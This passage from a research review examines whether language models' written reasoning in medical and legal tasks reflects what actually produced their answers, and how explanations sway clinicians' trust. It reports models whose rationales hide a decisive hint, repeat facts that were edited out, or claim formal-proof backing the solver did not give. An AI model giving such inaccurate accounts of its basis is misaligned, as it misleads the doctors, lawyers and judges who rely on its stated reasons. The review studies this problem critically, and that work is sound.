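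In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar removal test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and, for each, quoted the words in the question that supported it. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction mark and asked again. The answer changed after 10% of redactions for ChatGPT-5, 11% for Gemini and 12% for Claude.

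Redundancy affects this test too, as the paper's example shows. A baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. One redaction removes the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentions that he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, so the model still has almost all the information.

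Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that redactions improved answers more often than they harmed them, which they interpret as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Their own accuracy figures don't support this. For ChatGPT-5, redactions corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones. But it had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so a typical redaction gained about 2.5 answers and lost about 4.6. Accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. It also fell for Gemini, from 89% to 84%, and for Claude, from 86% to 78%. (The paper's text puts Claude's fall at one point, but its tables give eight, which fits the other figures.)

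In a more revealing test, the researchers added a hint to each question that named either the right option or a wrong one as the correct answer. They asked for an answer and two to four sentences of reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, right hint | Accuracy, wrong hint | Right hints acknowledged | Wrong hints acknowledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 100% | 26% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
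| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 100% | 20% | 0 of 100 | 51 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 99% | 13% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Most of the answers given with a right hint would have been right anyway, so there was little to disclose in the rationales. The informative cases are the 9 to 14 questions per model on which the right hint changed the answer. Nearly all of the new answers were correct, the hint had very probably produced them, and the rationales didn't mention it. A clinician who read one of them would see a correct answer with medical reasons and couldn't tell that the model had got the question wrong without the hint.

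The researchers detected acknowledgements by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler ones. When the hint was wrong, Claude chose the hinted option about 80% of the time, whether or not its reasoning mentioned the hint.

Other irrelevant cues had little effect. In a separate test, the researchers showed the models three solved examples in which the right answer was always option B. On new questions where B was wrong, the models picked it only 1% or 2% of the time.

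Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the usual standard, which counts a rationale as unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. No short text can report everything that influenced an answer, so a rationale may be incomplete without being false. They tested small general-purpose models on non-medical questions, and at least 80% of the rationales were unfaithful by the usual standard. For some models, more than half of those rationales passed a different test of faithfulness. One such test replaces the written reasoning with an ellipsis. If the answer changes, the reasoning had some influence on it, even though it never mentioned the hint.

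Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many rationales for the same question. When the hint was a suggestion from "a Stanford professor", one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made little difference. Their objection is therefore strongest for hints that a model sometimes mentions. It also does little to help a clinician, who usually sees one rationale rather than 16. If a suggestion in the prompt decided the answer, a rationale that doesn't mention it leaves out the most important part of the basis for that answer.

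### Editing the case and the reasoning

A model's explanation might omit facts of the case that affected its answer, or cite facts that didn't. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, looked for both by editing facts in medical questions and checking the new answer and reasoning together. They changed the patient's age or sex, negated a symptom, or reversed the severity of a condition. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly picked acetazolamide. After the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

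The audit covered 14 models, but the researchers had saved only the answer letters for the three commercial ones. The results below therefore come from the other 11 models and 10,615 edits.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues call the 72.9% the Chain-Decoupling Rate and use it as their main measure of unfaithfulness. They got this figure from a computer search for the edited words. The rate was 74.3% when a language model judged whether the reasoning had used the edit, going by meaning instead of matching words, so the result doesn't depend on exact wording.

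The rate is hard to interpret. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that 98.5% of the edits left the original answer defensible, so keeping it was usually reasonable. Good reasoning can also leave out a patient's age if it doesn't affect which drug is right. Xu and colleagues reply that faithful reasoning should still reflect a change in the clinical facts. That is convincing when the reasoning repeats the old fact, as with "acute" mountain sickness, because it is wrong about the case. It is less convincing when the reasoning only omits a detail that didn't matter, which the rate also counts.

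The right-hand column of the table avoids this problem because it covers cases where the edit did change the answer. Answers changed in 19.5% of cases, and in about 85% of those the reasoning never mentioned the edit, so a reader comparing the two responses couldn't have learned from the reasoning what caused the change. Some of these changes may have been responses to the wording rather than the new fact, since the models changed their answers about as often after harmless edits as after clinically meaningful ones.

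The decoupling rate varied widely between models. It was 94.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and only 50.9% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason at length, but the lower rate was mostly because that model's answers changed without any mention of the edit more often than most other models' answers did.

Xu and colleagues then kept the question unchanged but altered the model's written reasoning by cutting it short, deleting or swapping steps, changing numbers or inserting an irrelevant sentence. They had the model continue from the altered reasoning to an answer. For 11 of the 14 models, average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. The researchers also asked nine models for answers with and without written reasoning. The median difference was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly.

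These results show that the models could be just as accurate without intact reasoning. The question stayed in view, so a model could ignore the damaged steps and solve the problem afresh. The test therefore can't rule out that intact reasoning has some influence on the answer. The title's word "decorative" is appropriately modest, because Xu and colleagues use it for reasoning that doesn't drive the answer and reserve "unfaithful" for reasoning that also misdescribes what did. Decorative reasoning could still accurately describe what the model relied on and help a doctor check the answer.

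A side test produced a more direct example of right answers reached for unsound reasons. When the researchers reordered the options in three sets of questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 38.5%. Many of its original right answers apparently depended on the option's position in the list, perhaps because these public questions were in its training data. This was a single check on one older model, and Afolabi and colleagues found only small position effects in newer ones.

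### Swapping the law

In law, researchers can make an edit that should change the answer. Sadhu and colleagues kept the facts of a case fixed and asked a model about two different legal authorities. The verdict should not always change, because the same facts can violate both articles of a convention or neither. The most useful results therefore come from cases where the correct verdicts differ, such as when the court found a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. A model that answered both questions correctly would change its verdict in all of these cases.

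| Task | Authorities compared | Verdict changed, all sampled cases | Verdict changed, cases where it should |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European human rights cases | Article 8 and Article 3 | 31.0% to 58.6% | 21.4% to 53.3% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Criminal procedure and economic activity | 30.0% to 60.0% | 33.3% to 66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Two contract obligations | 43.3% to 50.0% | 50.0% to 66.7% |

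Each range runs from the least to the most responsive model. The first two rows cover five models and the third covers six. The Supreme Court task involves an authority only in a loose sense, because the model has to decide whether an opinion belongs to a given area of law.

Even in the best result, the verdict stayed the same in a third of the cases where it should have changed. Spare evidence can't justify this, because a model that gives the same verdict twice in this subset has got one of the two questions wrong. The test therefore measures legal accuracy as well as dependence on the named authority. Qwen3-8B, for example, was right on 88.9% of the Article 8 questions it answered in the full sample, and it changed its verdict in 48.1% of the cases where it should have. If it was equally accurate on those cases, then in at least 41% of them it was right about Article 8 but would have given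 the same verdict about Article 3, an error that a judge who saw only the Article 8 answer couldn't detect.

The prompt told the models to name the authority they were asked about, and they did so in 66.7% to 100% of their responses, usually in the opening sentence. Sadhu and colleagues hypothesize that the models first restate the authority as a formality and then decide from the pattern of facts. Their data can't separate this hypothesis from other explanations, such as a model using the authority later in its reasoning without repeating its name.

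Some of the verdicts that changed may have done so for reasons unrelated to law. Rewording the human rights question without changing the article changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts. Replacing the article with a placeholder that had no legal standing led two of the five models to change their verdicts more often than the real swap did. The samples were also small, with 30 cases per model and only 10 to 12 in the contract subset. The 95% intervals around individual models' results on the full samples are typically about 35 percentage points wide, so the rankings between models mean little.

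In a fourth task, on law, the models read an excerpt from a US court decision and chose which of five statements gave the holding of a cited case. Replacing the cited case's name with "Doe v. Roe" changed their choice only 0% to 21.7% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues point out that the surrounding text may already contain everything needed to choose. A lawyer who had never heard of the case could also answer from the excerpt, so the low figure is weak evidence that the models chose for bad reasons.

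Neither size nor legal training reliably closed the gap. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, changed its verdict in 76.7% of the sampled Supreme Court cases, more than any other model, but in only 40.0% of the human rights cases. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning for legal reasoning did no better overall than the general-purpose models.

### Answers presented as logical proof

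Formal logic should make it easier to check whether a conclusion follows from its stated reasons, because a computer can do it. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, applied formal logic to confidentiality agreements. A model read a passage of a contract and a statement about it, and had to decide whether the passage logically guarantees the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open.

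One confidentiality clause requires the recipient to use confidential information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. This doesn't strictly imply that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. A lawyer might reasonably assume that it does, but a logical proof must include that assumption explicitly.

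The researchers had five models translate the passage and the statement into formal logic. They then prompted each model to classify the example by running a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas. They also ran the solver themselves on the model's translation. If a model's answer came from the formal reasoning, the two results should match.

Models often presented conclusions as the output of formal reasoning when the solver had returned "neutral", meaning that the question was open. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" and found it in every model, at rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding cases where the model's translation or code was unusable lowers the highest rate to 28.6%.

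Yet the models' own answers were more accurate than the solver's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0% of the time when it classified the examples itself, while the solver was right 74.5% of the time on Claude's translations, all of which produced usable code. So in at least 8.5% of the examples, Claude gave the right answer although the logic it had written led to a wrong one. That logic can't have been the basis for those answers. Claude probably reached them by reading the contract informally, and it may have read it well. But a lawyer who relied on one of these answers because it appeared to come with a proof would be mistaken, since the written logic leads to a different answer.

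This is stronger evidence than most removal tests can give. The solver shows what the stated reasons imply, so there is no need to guess whether a cited reason was redundant.

### Small, old and newer models

Many of the models in these studies are small or old. The 72.9% decoupling rate comes from 11 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, most of them from 2023 or 2024. Bolla and colleagues tested some newer models, along with GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and OpenBioLLM, which has 8 billion parameters. The models in the legal authority swap had 8 to 14 billion parameters, except for the one with 70 billion. The strongest general-purpose systems tested were the three in the hint study, all released in 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2026 in the contract study.

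Doctors and lawyers can now use much stronger models. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tests several of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. To pass its strict standard, a model must reach the correct diagnosis, take all the required clinical actions and ask every essential question. This standard can catch a model that guesses the right disease without a proper work-up, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the reasons a model states are the ones that produced its diagnosis.

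It is unclear whether stronger models would do better on these tests. They should understand medicine and law better, so their answers should respond more reliably when a decisive fact or rule changes, which would help on tests like the authority swap. But they can also answer more questions without working through them in writing, so their written reasons may have less effect on their answers. The commercial models in the hint test were far more accurate than most models in the decoupling audit, and two of these commercial models never acknowledged a hint.

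Every medical audit described here also used questions with fixed options. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* calls the faithfulness of reasoning "the clearest gap" in the evaluation of clinical language models. It recommends extending the removal test to cases where the model writes its own list of possible diagnoses. Such a list would show changes that a single-letter answer can't, such as a disease dropping from first place to third when the test removes a cited finding. It would also be closer to clinical work, where clinicians don't get five options that include the right answer.

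## How do explanations change clinicians' reliance on AI advice?

Explanations tend to make people follow AI advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. In experiments published between 2024 and 2026, written explanations often had a stronger effect than heat maps, and people with little medical training were the easiest to sway. Experienced doctors seemed to resist wrong advice in one large study, but doctors in other experiments often followed it. These experiments mostly varied whether the explanations were true, and none varied whether they were faithful.

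### Four combinations of advice and explanation

Advice and the explanation that comes with it can each be right or wrong. Kayser and colleagues named the four combinations after their likely effect on a user.

| | Explanation mostly wrong | Explanation mostly correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice wrong | Revealing: the explanation exposes the error | Misleading: the explanation makes the error look right |
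| Advice right | Confusing: the explanation casts doubt on a right answer | Convincing: the explanation supports a right answer |

An explanation for wrong advice can still be mostly correct if, for example, it accurately describes a shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. Radiologists rated the explanations from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted those in the upper half of the ranking as "mostly correct", so the term is relative to the other explanations.

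The 85 doctors and medical students in the experiment had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 under each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a heat map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The same classifier gave all the advice, although participants believed they were working with four different AI models. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 70% of the time.

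Across all cases, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly whether they saw no explanation, text, a heat map, or both. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with both, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. They were also about 10 points more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a highly rated text than when it came with no explanation.

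Heat maps helped people tell good advice from bad more than text did. In the revealing and convincing combinations, where the quality of the explanation matches the quality of the advice, text and heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. In the other two combinations, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Text alone had neither effect, which suggests people agreed with it without paying much attention to its quality.

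Participants still preferred the text, rating it above heat maps on all five qualities in a survey afterwards. They also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, even though the two were equally accurate.

### Gains when the AI is right, losses when it is wrong

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. The participants were 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years in Wuhan, China, though the paper often calls them physicians. Each student worked through 15 cases, choosing among five drugs by dividing 100 percentage points between them. The student then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, with or without an explanation, and divided the points again. Accuracy was the share of points on the right drug, and students earned more money for being accurate. GPT-4o was right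 73.4% of the time, while the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without help.

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when GPT-4o was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Weighting each effect by how often it occurred gives the net gain:

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would do more harm than good only with an AI that was right less than about 44% of the time. Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports effects of +4.3 and −4.6 points, which would reduce the net gain to about 1.9 points. The direction is the same in both versions, but the size of the benefit evidently depends on how the researchers analysed the data.

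Laypeople showed a similar pattern in a larger study of skin disease. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who edited medical exam questions.) The laypeople looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some groups saw its prediction with a confidence level, and others saw the same prediction with a heat map, a set of similar images or a written explanation.

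| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They had the best overall result because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted a further 6.5 when it was wrong. At those rates, they would give a worse overall result than the prediction alone if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. The extra loss from written explanations when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but the overall differences between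 the four formats were not.

These totals weight all mistakes equally, but some medical mistakes do more harm than others. Most of the laypeople's improvement came from recognising harmless moles. A person who dismisses a melanoma because of a persuasive explanation may lose far more than several others gain from being reassured about a mole.

### Right advice with a wrong explanation

The "confusing" combination, in which the advice is right but the explanation has a low rating, is the closest these experiments come to advice that is right for the wrong reason. Poor explanations sometimes led participants to doubt the advice when they were heat maps, but less so when they were text. In this combination, Kayser and colleagues' participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text alone than with heat maps alone, because they agreed with the AI despite the poor explanation.

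The laypeople in the dermatology study behaved the same way. Three dermatologists had scored the explanations for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, Xu and colleagues found that text had an advantage of 11.7 points over heat maps and 9.2 points over similar images. Vague explanations contain little that a reader could identify as wrong, and Zewe's MIT News article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

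Specialists also followed correct advice that came with wrong explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from options. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

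The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's, or its top choice in the case of the list.

| Format | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
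| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

With step-by-step reasoning, a wrong explanation did not reduce radiologists' agreement with a right diagnosis. In the other two formats, agreement was 9 to 13 points lower when the explanation was wrong. The step-by-step result does not prove that the radiologists missed the mistakes, because some may have noticed them, read the scan for themselves and reached the same diagnosis, which would count as agreement.

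Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points above those working alone and 7.2 points above those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's errors. The table supports this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not with the single diagnosis. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or little or no explanation.

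Part of the advantage also came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after statistical adjustment for whether the advice and explanation were correct. But the researchers found no significant benefit from it when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They note that this restriction removes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. With 20 cases, and only four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step format, the experiment is too small to establish whether written reasoning helps specialists catch errors.

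### Explanations designed to mislead

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to see no explanation, a correct AI-generated explanation or a misleading one while answering questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The students had finished their foundational courses but not yet started their main hospital placements, according to a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026). The researchers designed the misleading explanations to be plausible, often by drawing a wrong conclusion from accurate premises.

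| Group (37 students each) | Accuracy | Wrong answers that matched the option promoted by the misleading text | Average confidence (scale of 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 21% | 25% | 1.42 |
| Correct explanation | 23% | 30% | 1.90 |
| Misleading explanation | 9% | 70% | 1.92 |

The students in the first group seem to have been close to guessing. Random guesses on a five-option question would be right 20% of the time, and a quarter of the wrong guesses would be for any given wrong option. In the misleading group, about 64% of all answers were the wrong option that the explanation supported (70% of the 91% that were wrong).

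Kayser and colleagues call a wrong explanation for a wrong answer "revealing", but it revealed nothing to these students because they did not know enough to see what was wrong with it. Such an explanation could therefore expose an error to a specialist but hide it from a beginner.

It is harder to explain why correct explanations barely helped. If the students had followed whatever they read, correct explanations should have raised their scores far above 21%, as GPT-4o's correct explanations did for the older students in Wuhan. The misleading explanations may have pointed more strongly to one option than the correct ones did. The result is therefore better evidence that beginners can be steered than that explanations do more harm than good. Teng and colleagues also made every explanation fully correct or fully misleading, and Solan reports their warning that this may overstate the effect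 of real AI output, which often mixes correct and misleading content.

Correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence by almost the same amount. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so they could no longer use their confidence to spot mistakes.

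### How far expertise protects doctors

The strongest claim that expertise protects people rests on the 153 physicians in the dermatology study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They had practiced for six years on average. Their task was much harder than the laypeople's because they had to name the skin disease in each photograph without a list of possible answers. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 points on average, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy in any format.

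That last result is less reassuring than it seems, because doctors who were right 11.5% of the time had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has deferred to the AI, but the accuracy score stays the same. The laypeople started at 69.7% on a question with two possible answers, so wrong advice could lower their scores much more.

To account for the difference in difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did. This is better evidence that experience matters, but the measure of reliance is imperfect. The researchers classed people as "deferential" if they got no case right when the AI was wrong. On a task this hard, someone who ignored the AI could easily meet that definition, so some of the gap between students and doctors may reflect diagnostic skill rather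 than willingness to defer.

Zewe's article reports that clinicians did best when they saw the prediction alone. In the study's December 2025 preprint, the prediction alone raised doctors' accuracy by 8.1 points more than the written explanation did, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.268). Written explanations had one clear benefit for doctors, whose confidence tracked their accuracy better than it did without any AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08).

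Among doctors given written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher for those who saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis than for those who saw it afterwards. The two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

In the other experiments, expertise did not always protect people from bad advice. Kayser and colleagues' participants could read chest X-rays, but they still agreed more with wrong advice when a good text accompanied it. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists were far more experienced, but when the top diagnosis on a ranked list was wrong, they gave the same diagnosis up to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, which may discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth.

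Khanna and colleagues found that explanations did the most harm to some of the most capable students in Wuhan, those who knew the material well and were suitably unsure of their answers. Explanations raised this group's score by 3.6 points when the AI was right but lowered it by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right 73.4% of the time, the result is a small net loss. Students who knew less but were very sure of themselves gained the most, because the explanations helped them correct their own mistakes. These are exploratory results from small subgroups, but they suggest that knowledge protects people less from wrong advice if they are also open to changing their minds.

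### Why a fluent explanation earns trust

A good explanation from a colleague is evidence of knowledge, because a person who is guessing tends to hesitate, hedge or give a weak reason. Listeners can use those signs to decide how far to trust the answer. Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model's advice lacks these signs, because the model generates an explanation for whatever it recommends, and the explanation is just as fluent when the recommendation is wrong. A reader who still treats fluency as evidence will give all such advice too much weight.

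They express this as a change to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a student gives a drug a probability *p* before the AI recommends it, the AI is right with probability *μ*, and its errors fall evenly on the other four drugs. The student's new probability is

*p* × *μ* × *w* / [*p* × *μ* × *w* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *μ*) / 4]

where *w* is the extra weight due to the explanation. Without an explanation, *w* is 1. For a student who starts at 30% and an AI that is right 73% of the time, the recommendation should raise the probability to about 82%. If a fluent explanation doubles the weight, the student ends up at 90%. The increase is the same whether the drug is right or wrong, because *w* depends only on how good the explanation sounds.

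The students updated as if explained advice were more reliable than it was. Their changes of mind implied an AI accuracy of 88.2% when GPT-4o was right and 79.2% when it was wrong, though its true accuracy was about 73%. But explanations raised the implied accuracy by only 4.3 points on average, so students were already giving the advice too much weight without them. These estimates also rely on the assumption that an explanation contains no useful information of its own. One of GPT-4o's explanations compared a patient's cholesterol and triglycerides with recommended limits, and a student who had forgotten those limits would have had a good reason to update further.

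Showing students GPT-4o's uncertainty did not cancel the effect. Some students saw probabilities for GPT-4o's top two choices, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for those who saw a single recommendation.

A common account of this kind of trust is that people read the explanation instead of checking the case. The results fit that account but don't show it directly. In Kayser and colleagues' study, participants spent 42.8 seconds on each X-ray with a text explanation and 36.0 seconds without an explanation. They may have spent the extra time reading, and the timings don't measure how carefully they looked at the image.

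People may instead check the AI's advice, but the explanation changes what they see. In one dermatology case, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. Its written explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves, a standard warning sign. A layperson who looked again with that in mind could find some asymmetry and take it as confirmation. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations seldom invented signs, but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to make out.

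This would also help explain why experience matters. Experts can test an explanation against what they already know, Orson Xu says in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the university department of the study's lead author. For less experienced users, Xu says, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". Even experts have to know what kind of explanation they are seeing. Clinicians must understand what an explanation is communicating, says Sarah Jabbour, who led a study of biased AI and heat maps, in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

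### What the studies varied

| Study | Combinations of advice and explanation | Varied truth? | Varied faithfulness? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kayser and colleagues, chest X-rays | All four | Yes | No |
| Khanna and colleagues, prescriptions | Right and wrong advice, with or without an explanation | Not separately from the advice | No |
| Xu and colleagues, skin disease | All four, by dermatologists' ratings | Yes | No |
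| Spitzer and colleagues, radiology | All four, with one missing for step-by-step reasoning | Yes | No |
| Teng and colleagues, exam questions | Right answer with correct explanation, wrong answer with misleading explanation | Yes, together with the answer | No |

Some of these explanations were unfaithful by design, although the researchers were not studying faithfulness. In the dermatology study, an image classifier made every diagnosis, and the researchers then gave the diagnosis to GPT-4V and asked it to write an explanation. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's calculations, so its text could match the classifier's basis only by coincidence. The large gains and losses in the last row of the laypeople's table therefore come from the kind of explanation this report is about. Because all the written explanations were produced this way, the study can't show whether faithful ones would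 have worked differently.

Trust also rose when the explanation reported a real step in the AI's calculation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes an AI that looks for individual signs of melanoma and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its explanation lists the signs it found, though it could still have used a shortcut to detect them. The researchers tested it with 116 clinicians, first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the explanation as well. According to the published abstract, dermatologists trusted the system more and were more confident in their own diagnoses with the explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone.

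Baer and colleagues did vary faithfulness in their line-chart experiment, but nobody in it had to decide whether to follow medical advice.

In a single case, as in the hospital example, a doctor can't tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one that looks the same, so a fluent explanation that had nothing to do with the diagnosis will earn as much extra trust as a faithful one. This argument closes only part of the gap because it doesn't extend to long-term use. Faithful and unfaithful explanations would differ in content from case to case, and a doctor who saw enough of them might begin to notice.

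## How do judges use risk scores and AI-written reasons?

US federal judges report using AI mainly for legal research, and few say that it informs their decisions or drafts their rulings. Courts have used risk scores for longer, but the scores seem to have changed rulings only modestly. In Pakistan, trial courts resolved more cases after judges got a generative AI assistant. None of this research tested whether the reasons given for the AI's advice were faithful, so it is better evidence of how much judges use AI than of how unfaithful reasons affect their rulings.

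### What federal judges use AI for

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in its survey population in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, about 62% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Linna believes this is the first study of AI use based on a random sample of federal judges, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

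The survey went to a random sample of judges, but only 22.3% replied. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, and others may have preferred not to disclose their use. The survey's margin of error, about nine percentage points either way, doesn't account for this possible bias. The answers also depended on the question. When asked what they used AI for, 51% said they did not use it in their work, including 15 who had just reported using one of the listed tools.

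Of the 110 judges who answered this question, 30.0% used AI for legal research, the most common use, and 15.5% used it to review documents. Five used it to inform decisions, two to make decisions and two to draft documents filed in cases.

Using AI for research can still influence a ruling. One judge used AI only for broad questions, "to help steer me towards appropriate authority or precedent". The tool affects which law the judge reads, even if the judge would not describe this as informing a decision. If it names a real case but misstates the holding, a judge who reads the case can catch the error. Omissions are harder to catch because, as Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence*, nothing in an AI's output reveals a precedent it has missed, so a reviewer would have to repeat the research to find it. Williams also found that existing studies of legal AI count errors but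 don't measure how often reviewers notice them.

Judges may not know when an AI has written the reasons they read. They reported that others in their chambers used AI more than they did themselves. While 39.8% said their staff used it for legal research, some did not know whether their staff used it. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI to write one on the same question. The AI's memo cited 11 cases, and ten were fake. A quick search can reveal fake cases, but it can't show whether the reasons an AI gives are the ones that produced its answer.

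The survey listed 12 tools, all chatbots or legal research products. It did not list risk assessment instruments, so its figures don't show how many federal judges see risk scores.

### What a COMPAS score depends on

Courts across the United States use COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool developed by Northpointe, which now operates as equivant. It calculates a raw score and converts it to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing the defendant with a local population. A score of 7 therefore ranks the defendant against other people and does not mean a 70% chance of reoffending.

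There are separate scores for reoffending in general and for violent reoffending. The developer's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the violent score, which amounts to:

raw score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × vocation and education + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three terms are subscales, each combining several questionnaire answers. The formula shows which factors affect the score and in which direction, but not their weights (*w*), so a judge can't tell from it how much of a defendant's score comes from age and how much from violence.

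Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out how age affects risk scores, using data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. They reasoned that the lowest raw score at each age should belong to someone with no criminal record whose first arrest was at that age, because every other factor would then add as little risk as possible. The lowest scores should therefore show the effect of age alone. They would form a straight line under the published formula, but they formed a curve, which the researchers approximated for the violent score with four straight segments.

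| Age | Estimated change in raw violent score per extra year |
| --- | --- |
| Up to about 22 | −0.205 |
| About 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| About 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
| Over 48 | −0.026 |

By this estimate, aging from 18 to 21 lowers the raw score by about 0.62, while aging from 50 to 53 lowers it by about 0.08.

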